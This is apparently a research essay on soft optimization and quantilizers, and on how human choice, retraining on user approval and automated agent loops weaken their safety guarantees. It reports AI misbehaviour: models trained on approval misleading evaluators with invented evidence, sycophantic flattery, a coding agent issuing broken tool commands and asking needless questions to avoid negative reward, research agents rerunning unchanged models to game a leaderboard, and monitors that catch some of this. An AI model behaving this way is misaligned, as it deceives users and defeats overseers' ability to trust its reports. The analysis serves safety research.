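None of the language models in these experiments had a fixed cap on the density ratio, because the cap in best-of-n selection rises with n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse a rule that sets the cap separately from the number of samples. The rule draws N outputs and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, except that it estimates the ranking from a sample.

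They measure a proxy's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between two ordinary outputs. Suppose this happens 1% of the time. If one of the two outputs comes from a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the proxy picks the wrong winner at most 10% of the time, because the quantilizer makes no output more than ten times as likely. This limit stays at 10% however many candidates the quantilizer draws, whereas for best-of-n selection it grows with n. Huang, Block and colleagues had already proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n selection gets worse beyond some number of draws, and that a different form of soft selection avoids this.

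These proofs cover only the quantilizer's own draws. If a user keeps the best of ten outputs by the same score, the limit on how often the winner is wrong rises from 10% to 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. This matters in practice because real scores did go wrong within a few hundred draws in the experiments. The experiments didn't test a quantilizer combined with a user's selection, so they don't show how often that combination would fail.

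Like the KL penalty, other limits on average change are weak against rare harms. Wachi and colleagues prove a safety bound for any rule that limits the chi-squared divergence, an average based on the squared density ratio. If one in 1,000 filtered outputs is unsafe, their bound on the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses an unsafe one is 9.6%, compared with 1% under the quantilizer's own guarantee.

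The experiments provide much less evidence about catastrophes. A small model answering school mathematics questions can't produce a disastrous output, however bad the score used to select its answers, and nearly all the measured failures were wrong answers or low ratings. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy on purpose, which their models could not do.

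Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most reported examples of gamed rewards are benign, and ask when gaming would become harmful. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and on periodic tests. An agent that acted at random would do little harm because it could hardly get a change accepted, but a far more capable agent could find extreme ways to raise the reward. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results.

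The agent that Marklund and colleagues describe searches every strategy open to it. A user who keeps one of twenty drafts from a quantilizer searches only among things that people might ordinarily do, and adds at most 4.3 bits of selection. That is enough to pick out a misleading business plan if one plan in a hundred is misleading and she can't tell, but far too little to find a one-in-a-billion disaster. A script that chains thousands of requests and keeps whatever scores best is much closer to that agent.

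## Whether the person choosing can recognise a bad result

The reply that human choice is accountable depends on how many harmful drafts a reviewer catches.

Let p be the small chance that one run produces a harmful draft, and d the fraction of harmful drafts that the reviewer catches. She draws k drafts, discards those she recognises as harmful and keeps her favourite of the rest. She can end up with a harmful draft only if some run produced one and she missed it, and the chance of that is at most

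k × p × (1 − d).

A single draft that nobody reviews carries a risk of p, so choosing among k reviewed drafts has a bound k(1 − d) times as high. Review makes up for the extra draws only if

d ≥ 1 − 1/k.

To keep the bound on risk no higher than the risk of using the first draft unread, a reviewer must catch half of the harmful drafts when choosing between two, 75% with four, 95% with twenty and 99% with a hundred. A reviewer who catches 90% and chooses among twenty has a bound twice as high as that risk.

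These are worst cases. If the harmful drafts she misses appeal to her no more than the harmless ones, her risk is only about p(1 − d), however many drafts she draws. Her risk approaches the bound when the harmful drafts she misses tend to be her favourites. This is quite likely, because whatever hides the harm in a business plan, such as a confident tone or a high profit forecast with no caveats, may also make the plan attractive.

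### Drafts that look best

A reviewer's success with ordinary plans can be a poor guide to her success with selected ones. Suppose one in 10,000 consultants' plans is ruinous. Of the ruinous plans, 95% are crude and she always spots them, while 5% are polished and she never does. In a test on ordinary consultants' plans, she would catch 95% of the ruinous ones, which is just enough to offset the added risk of choosing among twenty plans.

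Now she reviews plans from a quantilizer with q = 0.1, whose score rewards polish. The top tenth contains all the polished ruinous plans and none of the crude ones. One draft in 20,000 is then ruinous, and she catches none of the ruinous ones. If she draws twenty drafts and gives polish as much weight as the score does, her risk is about one in 1,000, or twenty times what the test suggested. Her detection rate has to be high for harmful drafts that score well, because the quantilizer has already removed the others.

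### When people improve on the machine's choice

People can add something useful to a machine's selection. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a ten-by-ten map. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, trying to save as much forest as possible. An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile, and players could choose only among tiles that scored close to the best. The researchers varied how close a tile's score had to be, from settings that left the player no choice to one that allowed any burning tile.

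People playing alone did much worse than the AI. They did best choosing from tiles the AI had shortlisted, when the shortlist admitted tiles within roughly a tenth of the scoring range from the top. At that setting they did about 30% better than people alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone. This resembles a quantilizer with a user at the end, because a machine removes most of the options and a person picks from the rest. The players evidently saw something that wasn't in the AI's ranking, but they added much less than the AI did.

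But the game suited human judgement. The players and the AI had the same goal, the consequences of a bad move soon showed up on the map, and the game had no equivalent of a hidden harm. Straitouri and colleagues also found the best setting by testing many on real players and comparing the true results, which a firm can't do with strategies that might crash a market. They describe the task as a toy game and say that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety.

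### Evaluators facing a model trained on approval

Human judgement did much worse in a test where the model had been trained to win approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, questions about long stories. For each question, a model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, which used a reward model that imitated human judgements.

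The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made wrong answers more convincing. Evaluators accepted 41% of them before the training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward model, built from the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors, the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 70%. In a programming version, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed simple tests but failed others.

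In the first of these comparisons, the evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. At 59%, a reviewer could choose between two drafts and the upper bound on risk would still be below the risk of using one unread draft, but at 35% the bound would exceed that risk even with only two drafts.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how the model came to mislead people. They report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never saw the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to give answers that only sound right. When they reran one of the three experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training,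 and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. They had no human evaluators, and they don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

The critique greatly weakens the 2024 result as evidence about ordinary training, but people in the study still accepted most of the persuasive wrong answers they saw. An outer loop could also reproduce the faulty set-up by accident. If users keep the plans that sound right without checking them against the company's accounts, and a developer trains the next model on those plans, nothing in the process rewards accuracy.

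### Preferring the flattering answer

Users may also prefer a worse answer because it is pleasant. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. They chose 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all by people the forum had judged to be at fault. The 11 models tested told these people that they were not at fault in an average of 51% of cases.

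In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published a larger version in *Science* in 2026, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the answer came from an AI reduced the effect.

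The senior author, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. But knowing this in general apparently doesn't help them discount a particular answer that takes their side.

Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so the experiments didn't test how people choose between drafts. But someone who rates flattery higher when she sees it alone will probably also choose it from twenty drafts. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't see the drafts and has no say in which one she keeps.

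### How often experts agree

A firm could leave the choice to specialists and have them debate it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried this with ten AI safety researchers, who scored research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair.

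The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, barely above chance, and 49% of the time after it. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, and these were less than a fifth of the total. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of those preferences, while the best AI model, Fable 5, matched 60%.

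Discussion fixed some plain mistakes, such as one researcher's misreading of a proposal, which is part of what defenders of accountable choice hope for. The researchers also disagreed about whether a technique would work, and discussion didn't necessarily settle those disagreements. Even where they agreed, nobody knows whether they were right, because nobody had carried out the proposals.

Experts may find it harder still to choose among the last few candidates, which are often close in quality. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) compared a trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers. Three graduate students with reviewing experience judged each pair, and all three agreed on only 5–12% of pairs, depending on the criterion. Three people picking at random among "better", "worse" and "equal" would agree about 11% of the time.

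None of these proposals was dangerous, however, and spotting a disastrous plan may be much easier than ranking two decent ones. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that experts can explain why the plan they kept was the best of the twenty. If their reasons would have convinced only half of their colleagues, giving those reasons does little to make the choice accountable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

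The best-documented case of users' approval making a model worse comes from OpenAI. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

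Before the update's release, automated evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a popular update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

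The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the misbehaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback.

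People sensed a fault that the metrics had missed, and the company withdrew the update within days, which is some evidence in favour of human outer loops. But users' ratings had helped cause the fault, and the update then passed its final test because users liked it. The testers' doubts did not stop the release. In the detection calculation, a harmful draft counts as caught only if the person who notices it can stop it, so a reviewer whom the company overrules adds nothing to d.

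### Preventing harm and assigning blame

People were accountable in the GPT-4o case in the sense that the company publicly explained and corrected its mistake. This kind of accountability limits harms that build up over time, because withdrawing a product after five days prevents the harm it would have done later. It is much less use against a trading strategy that sets off a crash on its first morning, because the firm's analysts could not undo the crash by explaining who had approved the strategy and why.

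OpenAI's changes after the rollback were meant to prevent harm. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Farquhar and colleagues had the same aim with MONA, in which an overseer must approve each action before anyone knows the result. Investigating one failure can make people more likely to detect the next, as OpenAI's inquiry did, provided they can recover from the first.

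The prospect of blame can also prevent harm by making reviewers more careful, but only if careful reviewers can find the fault. Wen and colleagues paid their story evaluators twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and the evaluators still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. In a retraining loop it is also hard to say who should be careful, since millions of people pressed a thumbs-up button on answers they liked and none of them chose the resulting model.

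### Preferences that follow the output

So far the reviewers' standards have stayed the same while the system changed, as they do in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem on retraining. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, one list of numbers describes each output's features, and another describes how much users currently like each feature. Users tend to pick outputs whose features match their preferences. After each round of retraining, those preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new system's outputs.

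Suppose 60% of a system's business plans are flattering and 40% are frank, and users start with no preference between them. If users stayed indifferent, retraining on their picks would leave the shares unchanged. But if β is 0.1, seeing more flattery makes them like it slightly more, so they pick it slightly more often and the next system produces more of it. If users choose among very many plans, with preferences as decisive as in Wei and colleagues' experiments, flattering plans make up about 98% of the output after seven rounds.

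Wei and colleagues call the end of this process winner lock-in. When the developer trains only on users' picks, the system ends up producing a single output, and users' preferences come to match it exactly. Any output can win, depending on where the system and its users started. After lock-in, even honest reviewers would find little to complain about, because they now like what the system produces.

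The proof applies only when users' preferences are already close to the winner's features and the winner already makes up more than three-quarters of the output. The experiments instead started with an image generator whose pictures were split about equally among ten classes. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, cats took over. But β was only 0.01 in these runs, so preferences had little time to change. The takeovers mainly show the effect of repeatedly selecting for users' initial taste, which Ferbach and colleagues' fixed-taste theorem already predicts.

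Mixing in reference data, which users haven't selected, can remove the dependence on the starting point. If selected outputs make up a small enough share s of the training data, the system and its users always settle into the same equilibrium. The condition is

s × (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1,

where L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly a change in the output carries over to the next round, L₂ = 2τ × e^(4τ) does the same for a change in preferences, and τ measures how decisively users choose. For users who are almost indifferent, selected outputs have to stay below a sixth of the data. At τ = 5, the value in the experiments, they would have to stay below one in ten billion.

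No developer could work within that limit, but Wei and colleagues regard it as a worst case, and they needed far less reference data in their experiments. With 90% real photographs in each round, the ten classes stayed roughly equal whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. With 50%, four classes the researchers wanted to protect each fell below 8% of the output. When the researchers chose reference pictures to favour those four classes, all four stayed above 8%, even though two-thirds of the training data was selected.

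Whoever assembles the reference data therefore makes much of the decision. This is arguably an advantage for a quantilizer, because its designers already have to choose a base distribution they consider safe. They would need to keep a copy of that data from before users' tastes began to change.

### Users who choose badly on purpose

Some of the people choosing may want the system to go wrong. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to use a rival's image generator and pick pictures that ordinary users would dislike. The rival then retrains its model on a mixture of honest and malicious picks.

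Even under attack, the model improves for ordinary users if they also tend to like the outputs that malicious users reward (formally, if the covariance between the two groups' exponentiated rewards is positive). If the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the model may get worse for ordinary users from round to round.

In the experiments, simulated users preferred some classes of picture to others, and the attacker could reverse the stated preference in 20% of the comparisons. When the attacker chose which comparisons to reverse, the generator eventually produced mostly the classes that users liked least. Reversing a random 20% did less damage, although the results varied a lot between runs. Ordinary carelessness is more like the random case, so a loop might work despite many careless users and still fail against a smaller number of people who coordinate.

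Adding real photographs pulled the generator's output back towards the mix of classes in the photographs, but not towards what users preferred. Wei and Zhang conclude that real data is not a sufficient defence, which is right for a system meant to please its users. But a quantilizer's guarantee depends on staying close to the base distribution, and real data does protect that guarantee. With enough reference data in the mix, the limit on how common any output can become holds even if every user is malicious. Attackers could exceed the limit only by corrupting the reference data.

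## Whether the loop stays slow, human and limited

A reviewer who misses some harmful plans may still do little damage if she makes few choices. Defenders of human outer loops rely on this when they argue that people choose slowly and make few choices.

### What a hundred choices add up to

Keeping one output out of four applies at most two bits of selection. A hundred such choices can add up to 200 bits, but if the tasks are unrelated, each result still gets at most two bits of selection.

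Suppose a consultant uses a quantilizer to write plans for 100 separate clients, and each draft has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being ruinous. If she always takes the first draft, the chance that she ruins at least one client is about 1 in 1,000. If she picks one of four drafts for each client, the chance is at most 4 in 1,000. Her choices total 200 bits of selection, but only 2 bits apply to each plan, and the risks of the separate plans add together.

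Her picks do compound on a single plan if each draft she picks is the starting point for the next four. Ten linked picks can make a final plan about a million (4¹⁰) times more likely than random picks would. At five minutes a pick, this takes her less than an hour. Human slowness is therefore a good defence when people use a system for many unrelated jobs, but a weak one when they spend an afternoon refining one thing.

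### When people stop

Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, studied linked choices of this kind with 60 participants. Twenty shortened news articles, twenty improved the colours of photographs, and twenty simplified 3D models. In each round, a participant ranked four versions. From the fifth round on, the system used the rankings to choose the settings for the next four versions, and participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of twenty rounds.

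The more experienced participants were less satisfied with their results than the novices. They also went on for significantly more rounds in the photo task, but not in the other two. Even so, the novices' results were about as good by the researchers' measures, except that experienced participants preserved the surfaces of the 3D models slightly better. "Experienced" is relative here, since nobody in the 3D group claimed to be an expert and 60% had never worked in the field.

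This slightly weakens the defence, because a firm would want its most knowledgeable people to do the choosing, and they may be the hardest to satisfy and so add the most selection. But the systems in the study offered little to select from. The photo tool had five settings, which have about ten billion combinations (33 bits) if adjusted to the nearest hundredth, all of them harmless. A language model that writes business plans does not limit selection in this way.

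Many loops end because people give up. *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) describes two professional 3D artists who used a similar system at work for three months. Of their 549 sessions, 415 ended after the first four models. The other 134 lasted about four rounds on average and 23 at most, and only 16 of them produced a model the artist found satisfactory. In a laboratory version with 20 participants, 97 of 200 sessions ended well, after an average of about five rounds.

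At two bits a round, four rounds supply at most eight bits and 23 rounds at most 46. The real amounts were probably much smaller, because the ratings were erratic, and nearly random choices add almost no selection in any direction. One artist rated two identical models in the same round 4 and 1 out of 5, and an artist admitted changing objectives partway through a session. Careless rating can still reward a model with a hidden fault. One artist gave top marks to a wheel whose geometry was broken at the back, because the screen showed it from the front.

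More recent figures from a commercial product also suggest short loops. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports on a creative assistant that finds and generates designs. Its chat sessions averaged 2.65 prompts, and chat users reformulated their requests at a rate of 44.4%. Most of these users were asking for changes to an output they had seen, such as making it bluer, rather than rerunning the same prompt, so their requests formed a chain. But a chain of three at q = 0.1 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 1 in 1,000, and most people seem to stop at about that point.

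### Many users and one model

The consultant's hundred choices stay unrelated only until a developer trains a model on them. The training picks up whatever they have in common, such as a liking for confident forecasts, and this affects every later plan. The same happens when the choices come from a hundred different people. For example, the thumbs-ups that contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update carried at most one bit each and came from people talking about different things.

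Pooled choices can also change a model quickly. Cursor uses people's interactions with its coding agent, Composer, as a training signal and can produce a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, the signal comes from billions of tokens of real use. The training led users of Composer 1.5 to keep its edits 2.28% more often and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

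Ten rounds of retraining on one pick in four allow the same millionfold increase as the consultant's ten linked picks. Ten versions at five-hour intervals take only a little over two days, so the time between updates doesn't usefully limit the increase. Changes of two or three per cent do suggest that Cursor's updates are far gentler than this.

The loop also selected for behaviour that no programmer wanted. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands to its tools. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, because an edit it never made couldn't count against it. Each programmer worked at human speed and judged only her own code, and none of them could see what their judgements were jointly rewarding.

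### Loops that run themselves

A person doesn't have to do the rerunning at all. A coding agent can write a program, run the tests, read the errors and try again until the tests pass, and research agents treat experiments in much the same way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, document one such loop in detail. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. They worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time:

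1. Four agents survey the published research on the problem.
2. Five research agents read the survey and a shared leaderboard of earlier attempts. Each searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one.
3. The agent writes a short paper describing its method. The system freezes this paper before anyone knows the result.
4. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it uses a forbidden shortcut, such as training on test data.
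5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
6. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if the model has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
7. The score goes on the leaderboard, and the agent starts again.

The loop runs for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving, and the method at the top of the leaderboard wins. People chose the problem, the benchmarks and the rules, but nobody chose between methods along the way. The winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which would be about 7.2 bits of selection if the attempts had been independent. But the agents could copy and extend the leading method's code, so selection also built up from one attempt to the next.

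In this case the selection was beneficial, as the winning methods for all ten problems improved the models on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best of those ideas after an average of 6.4 hours, although the researchers couldn't test and revise theirs. The choice of score probably helped, because it was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others.

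Anthropic's search for new enzymes in September 2026 was much larger. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists asked Claude to search a database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, they found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, chose about 3,500 for closer analysis and cut those to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside an unusual enzyme, checked the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review.

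Narrowing 200,000 candidates to 3,500 takes 5.8 bits of selection, narrowing those to 20 takes another 7.5, and choosing one of the 20 takes another 4.3, for a total of 17.6 bits. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

The agents were sorting enzymes that already existed, and choosing a rare enzyme from a database doesn't make it more dangerous. But a loop of this size would break a quantilizer's guarantee. With q = 0.1 and a one-in-a-million risk, a user can apply only 16.6 bits of further selection before the guarantee fails, and a script that kept one plan out of 200,000 would exceed that in less than a day. The enzyme search is also not the only loop of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that when Anthropic had Claude design proteins that bind to chosen targets, the models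 generated and screened their own candidates, using up to 12,500 hours of processor time in one 48-hour session.

### Setting the goal and seeing the winner

In both research loops, people set the goal at the start and examined the results at the end, which is still useful. Before any laboratory work, scientists at Anthropic discard most of the candidates Claude reports, and they do all of the laboratory work themselves. In biology, the slow human step comes just before anything happens in the world. A trading firm has no such step unless it builds one, because a script that finds a strategy can also place the orders.

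Accounts differ on how much the people contributed at the start. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had described the same DNA pattern in unpublished doctoral research, thinks the search probably relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the work as mostly, though not entirely, Claude's. If Mestre is right, people directed the loop more than it appeared, but they did so before the agents ran and still didn't compare the 200,000 candidates.

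A person who sees only the top-scoring plan can accept or reject it, which is one bit. Suppose a script draws 200,000 plans from the quantilizer and shows her the one with the highest predicted profit. If each draw has a one-in-100,000 chance of being ruinous, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the plans is ruinous. If ruinous plans also have the highest predicted profits, the script will show her one whenever it has drawn one. Even if she recognises 95% of them and stops after a rejection, she will accept a ruinous plan 4.3% of the time, thousands of times as often as if she had accepted a single draw without reading it.

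Her detection rate may well be lower than 95%, because polished plans could fool her as they fooled the reviewer of twenty drafts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this worry about AI systems that do safety research. Many judgements in such research are vague and hard to supervise, so the results could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable answers partly to avoid this, and they don't claim their results extend to research that is harder to score.

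She also can't tell from the winning plan how many others it beat. A very high profit forecast is mildly encouraging if it is the best of five but rather suspicious if it is the best of 200,000, because a search that large is likely to find a plan whose profit is badly overestimated.

### Capping the runs and keeping the rejects

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of runs. Choosing among k finished drafts multiplies a plan's original probability by at most k/q, so with ten runs at q = 0.1, a one-in-a-million plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being adopted. Chen and colleagues limit total time to 48 hours and training to half an hour per attempt, which has a similar effect.

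A cap on the number of requests counts ten drafts of one plan the same as ten requests that build on each other, even though the multiplier for the chain is ten billion. A daily cap also doesn't stop people from carrying work over to the next day, and ten runs a day come to 3,650 a year. Like an oracle limited to short answers, a capped system is safe only if people don't assemble its outputs into something that nobody has checked.

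A log of discarded outputs doesn't restrict anyone, but it shows the reviewer some of what she misses when she sees only the winner. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much such records help. They used two open-source systems that write research papers without human help, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave both an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the answer couldn't be in either system's training data. When choosing which experiments to report, both systems favoured those that did well on the final test data, even when the same methods had done badly in training or validation.

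A reader of the finished paper sees only the good result. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the research for faults of this kind. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% when it could also read the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals require the logs and code, though even with these the auditor got about a quarter of the cases wrong.

Chen and colleagues also relied on records. After their experiments, a monitor checked the agents' full working for 1,601 methods and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Nobody could have detected this from the score alone, and one lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor was automated because the logs are far too long for a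 person to read. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to escape notice.

### A budget for the whole loop

False positives accumulate when a researcher runs many tests. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the usual 5% allowance for a false positive among the tests, so each of twenty tests has to pass at 0.25%. It works because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The k/q limit on repeated draws comes from the same kind of sum, so a designer can likewise fix the total amount of selection allowed for each decision and divide it between the machine and the people.

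Suppose a firm will tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of adopting a plan that one consultant in a million would write. Its selection process can then make such a plan up to 1,000 times more likely, which is about ten bits of selection. The table shows some ways to use those ten bits.

| How the firm reaches its plan | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 draws from a plain imitation of consultants | 1,000 |
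| Best of 100 draws at q = 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Best of 10 draws at q = 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Three linked requests at q = 0.1, one draw each | 1,000 |
| Two linked requests at q = 0.1, best of three draws each | 900 |
| Nine linked requests at q = 0.5, one draw each | 512 |
| One round of retraining on quantilized picks (one in four), then the best of two draws at q = 0.1 | 800 |

The budget makes the machine optimize more softly as people do more of the choosing, much as the Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. A vendor who knows that a customer wants to compare 500 drafts can set q to 0.5, and one who expects 20 drafts can set it to 0.02. Three linked requests use as much of the budget as a hundred separate drafts, which few users would guess.

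This budget has the same weaknesses as the Bonferroni correction. Statisticians disagree about which tests belong together, and a firm would have to decide which runs belong to one decision. If it counts a pricing scheme and the marketing campaign built on it as two decisions, each gets a multiplier of 1,000, and the combination can be a million times as likely as it would be if consultants had written both. The budget also depends on someone knowing the base risk. If one consultant in 10,000 would write the ruinous plan, a multiplier of 1,000 allows a 10% chance of adopting it.

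The more serious weakness is that someone has to see all the runs to count them. Suppose a vendor enforces the budget by allowing each account 100 draws at q = 0.1 for any one plan. A user with ten accounts can compare 1,000 drafts, which raises the limit on her risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With a thousand accounts, the limit reaches 100%. The vendor would find nothing wrong in its records, because every account stays within its allowance.

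Chaining requests across vendors takes even less effort. A user makes three linked requests to one company's quantilizer, pastes the result into another company's and makes three more. Each company sees a multiplier of 1,000, but the combined multiplier is a million, which removes the guarantee for a one-in-a-million plan.

A vendor could check identities to stop people from opening extra accounts. But vendors would have to share records of what their customers ask to catch the chain, and no vendor can count the runs of a model that a user has downloaded to her own computer. Runs are easier to count where people act on the result. A trading firm knows, or can find out, how many strategies its analysts considered, and a journal can ask for the logs behind a paper, as Luo and colleagues propose. The firm and the journal both depend on the people who ran the loop to report all of it, and an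 analyst who tried 5,000 strategies on a private account can submit an accurate log of only the last hundred.

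## Whether developers would keep soft optimization under competition

A vendor that limits how hard its system optimizes and counts its customers' runs gives up some performance, while its rivals may not. If customers go wherever the results are best, the vendor has to loosen the limit or lose them. On this third view, the argument about outer loops hardly matters, because competition will remove soft optimization before users can undo it.

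### The cost of optimizing less

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this view some support. It attributes the appeal of limiting optimization to the intuition that gaming a reward takes more optimization than doing the task as intended, so a limit might prevent gaming even when nobody can detect it. But the limit restricts a system's planning and execution everywhere, including on harmless tasks, so the company does "not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation". This is a forecast, and the same document calls for more experiments on how much such methods reduce performance and whether they can become competitive.

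A developer could also lose the limit gradually, through the small, tempting increases that a commenter on Gillen's proposal warned about. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.09 raises the average score by about 0.05 standard deviations and the limit on hidden cost from 10 times the base cost to 11 times. Neither change looks important, but after 22 cuts of the same proportion, q is about 0.01 and the limit is about 100 times the base cost. *Embedded Agency* describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If the harm is a one-in-a-million event, a developer watching for damage will probably see none along the way.

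Gillen concedes in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that the limit on optimization "will be tempting to bypass". The limit permits strong optimization only when designers are very sure what people value, so it would hold capabilities down until methods for learning values improve a lot. Gillen also quotes an older warning that programmers might switch off an inconvenient safeguard just for the cases that seem safe. The optimizer would then find any flaw in their idea of a safe case.

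One reader of Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* made a similar point about systems whose every step people understand. Ought hoped organisations would insist that each component make sense by itself. The reader doubted they would, because anyone running such a system would face strong pressure to train the whole system on its results. If the reader is right, competition also threatens the defence of human outer loops, which depends on people choosing for reasons they can explain.

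### Reasoning models and the KL penalty

Developers seldom use quantilizers, so the nearest test of these predictions is what they have done with the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for using the penalty when training on human preferences, which is that the model may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert presents the penalty in the same setting but notes that best practices differ for training on tasks with checkable answers.

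Those practices took shape in 2025, when many teams were training models to reason at length about mathematics and code. In March, ByteDance and its academic partners published *DAPO* (2025), an openly documented training system that omits the penalty. They argued that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. They also replaced the learned reward model with a check on the final answer, because learned reward models are prone to gaming.

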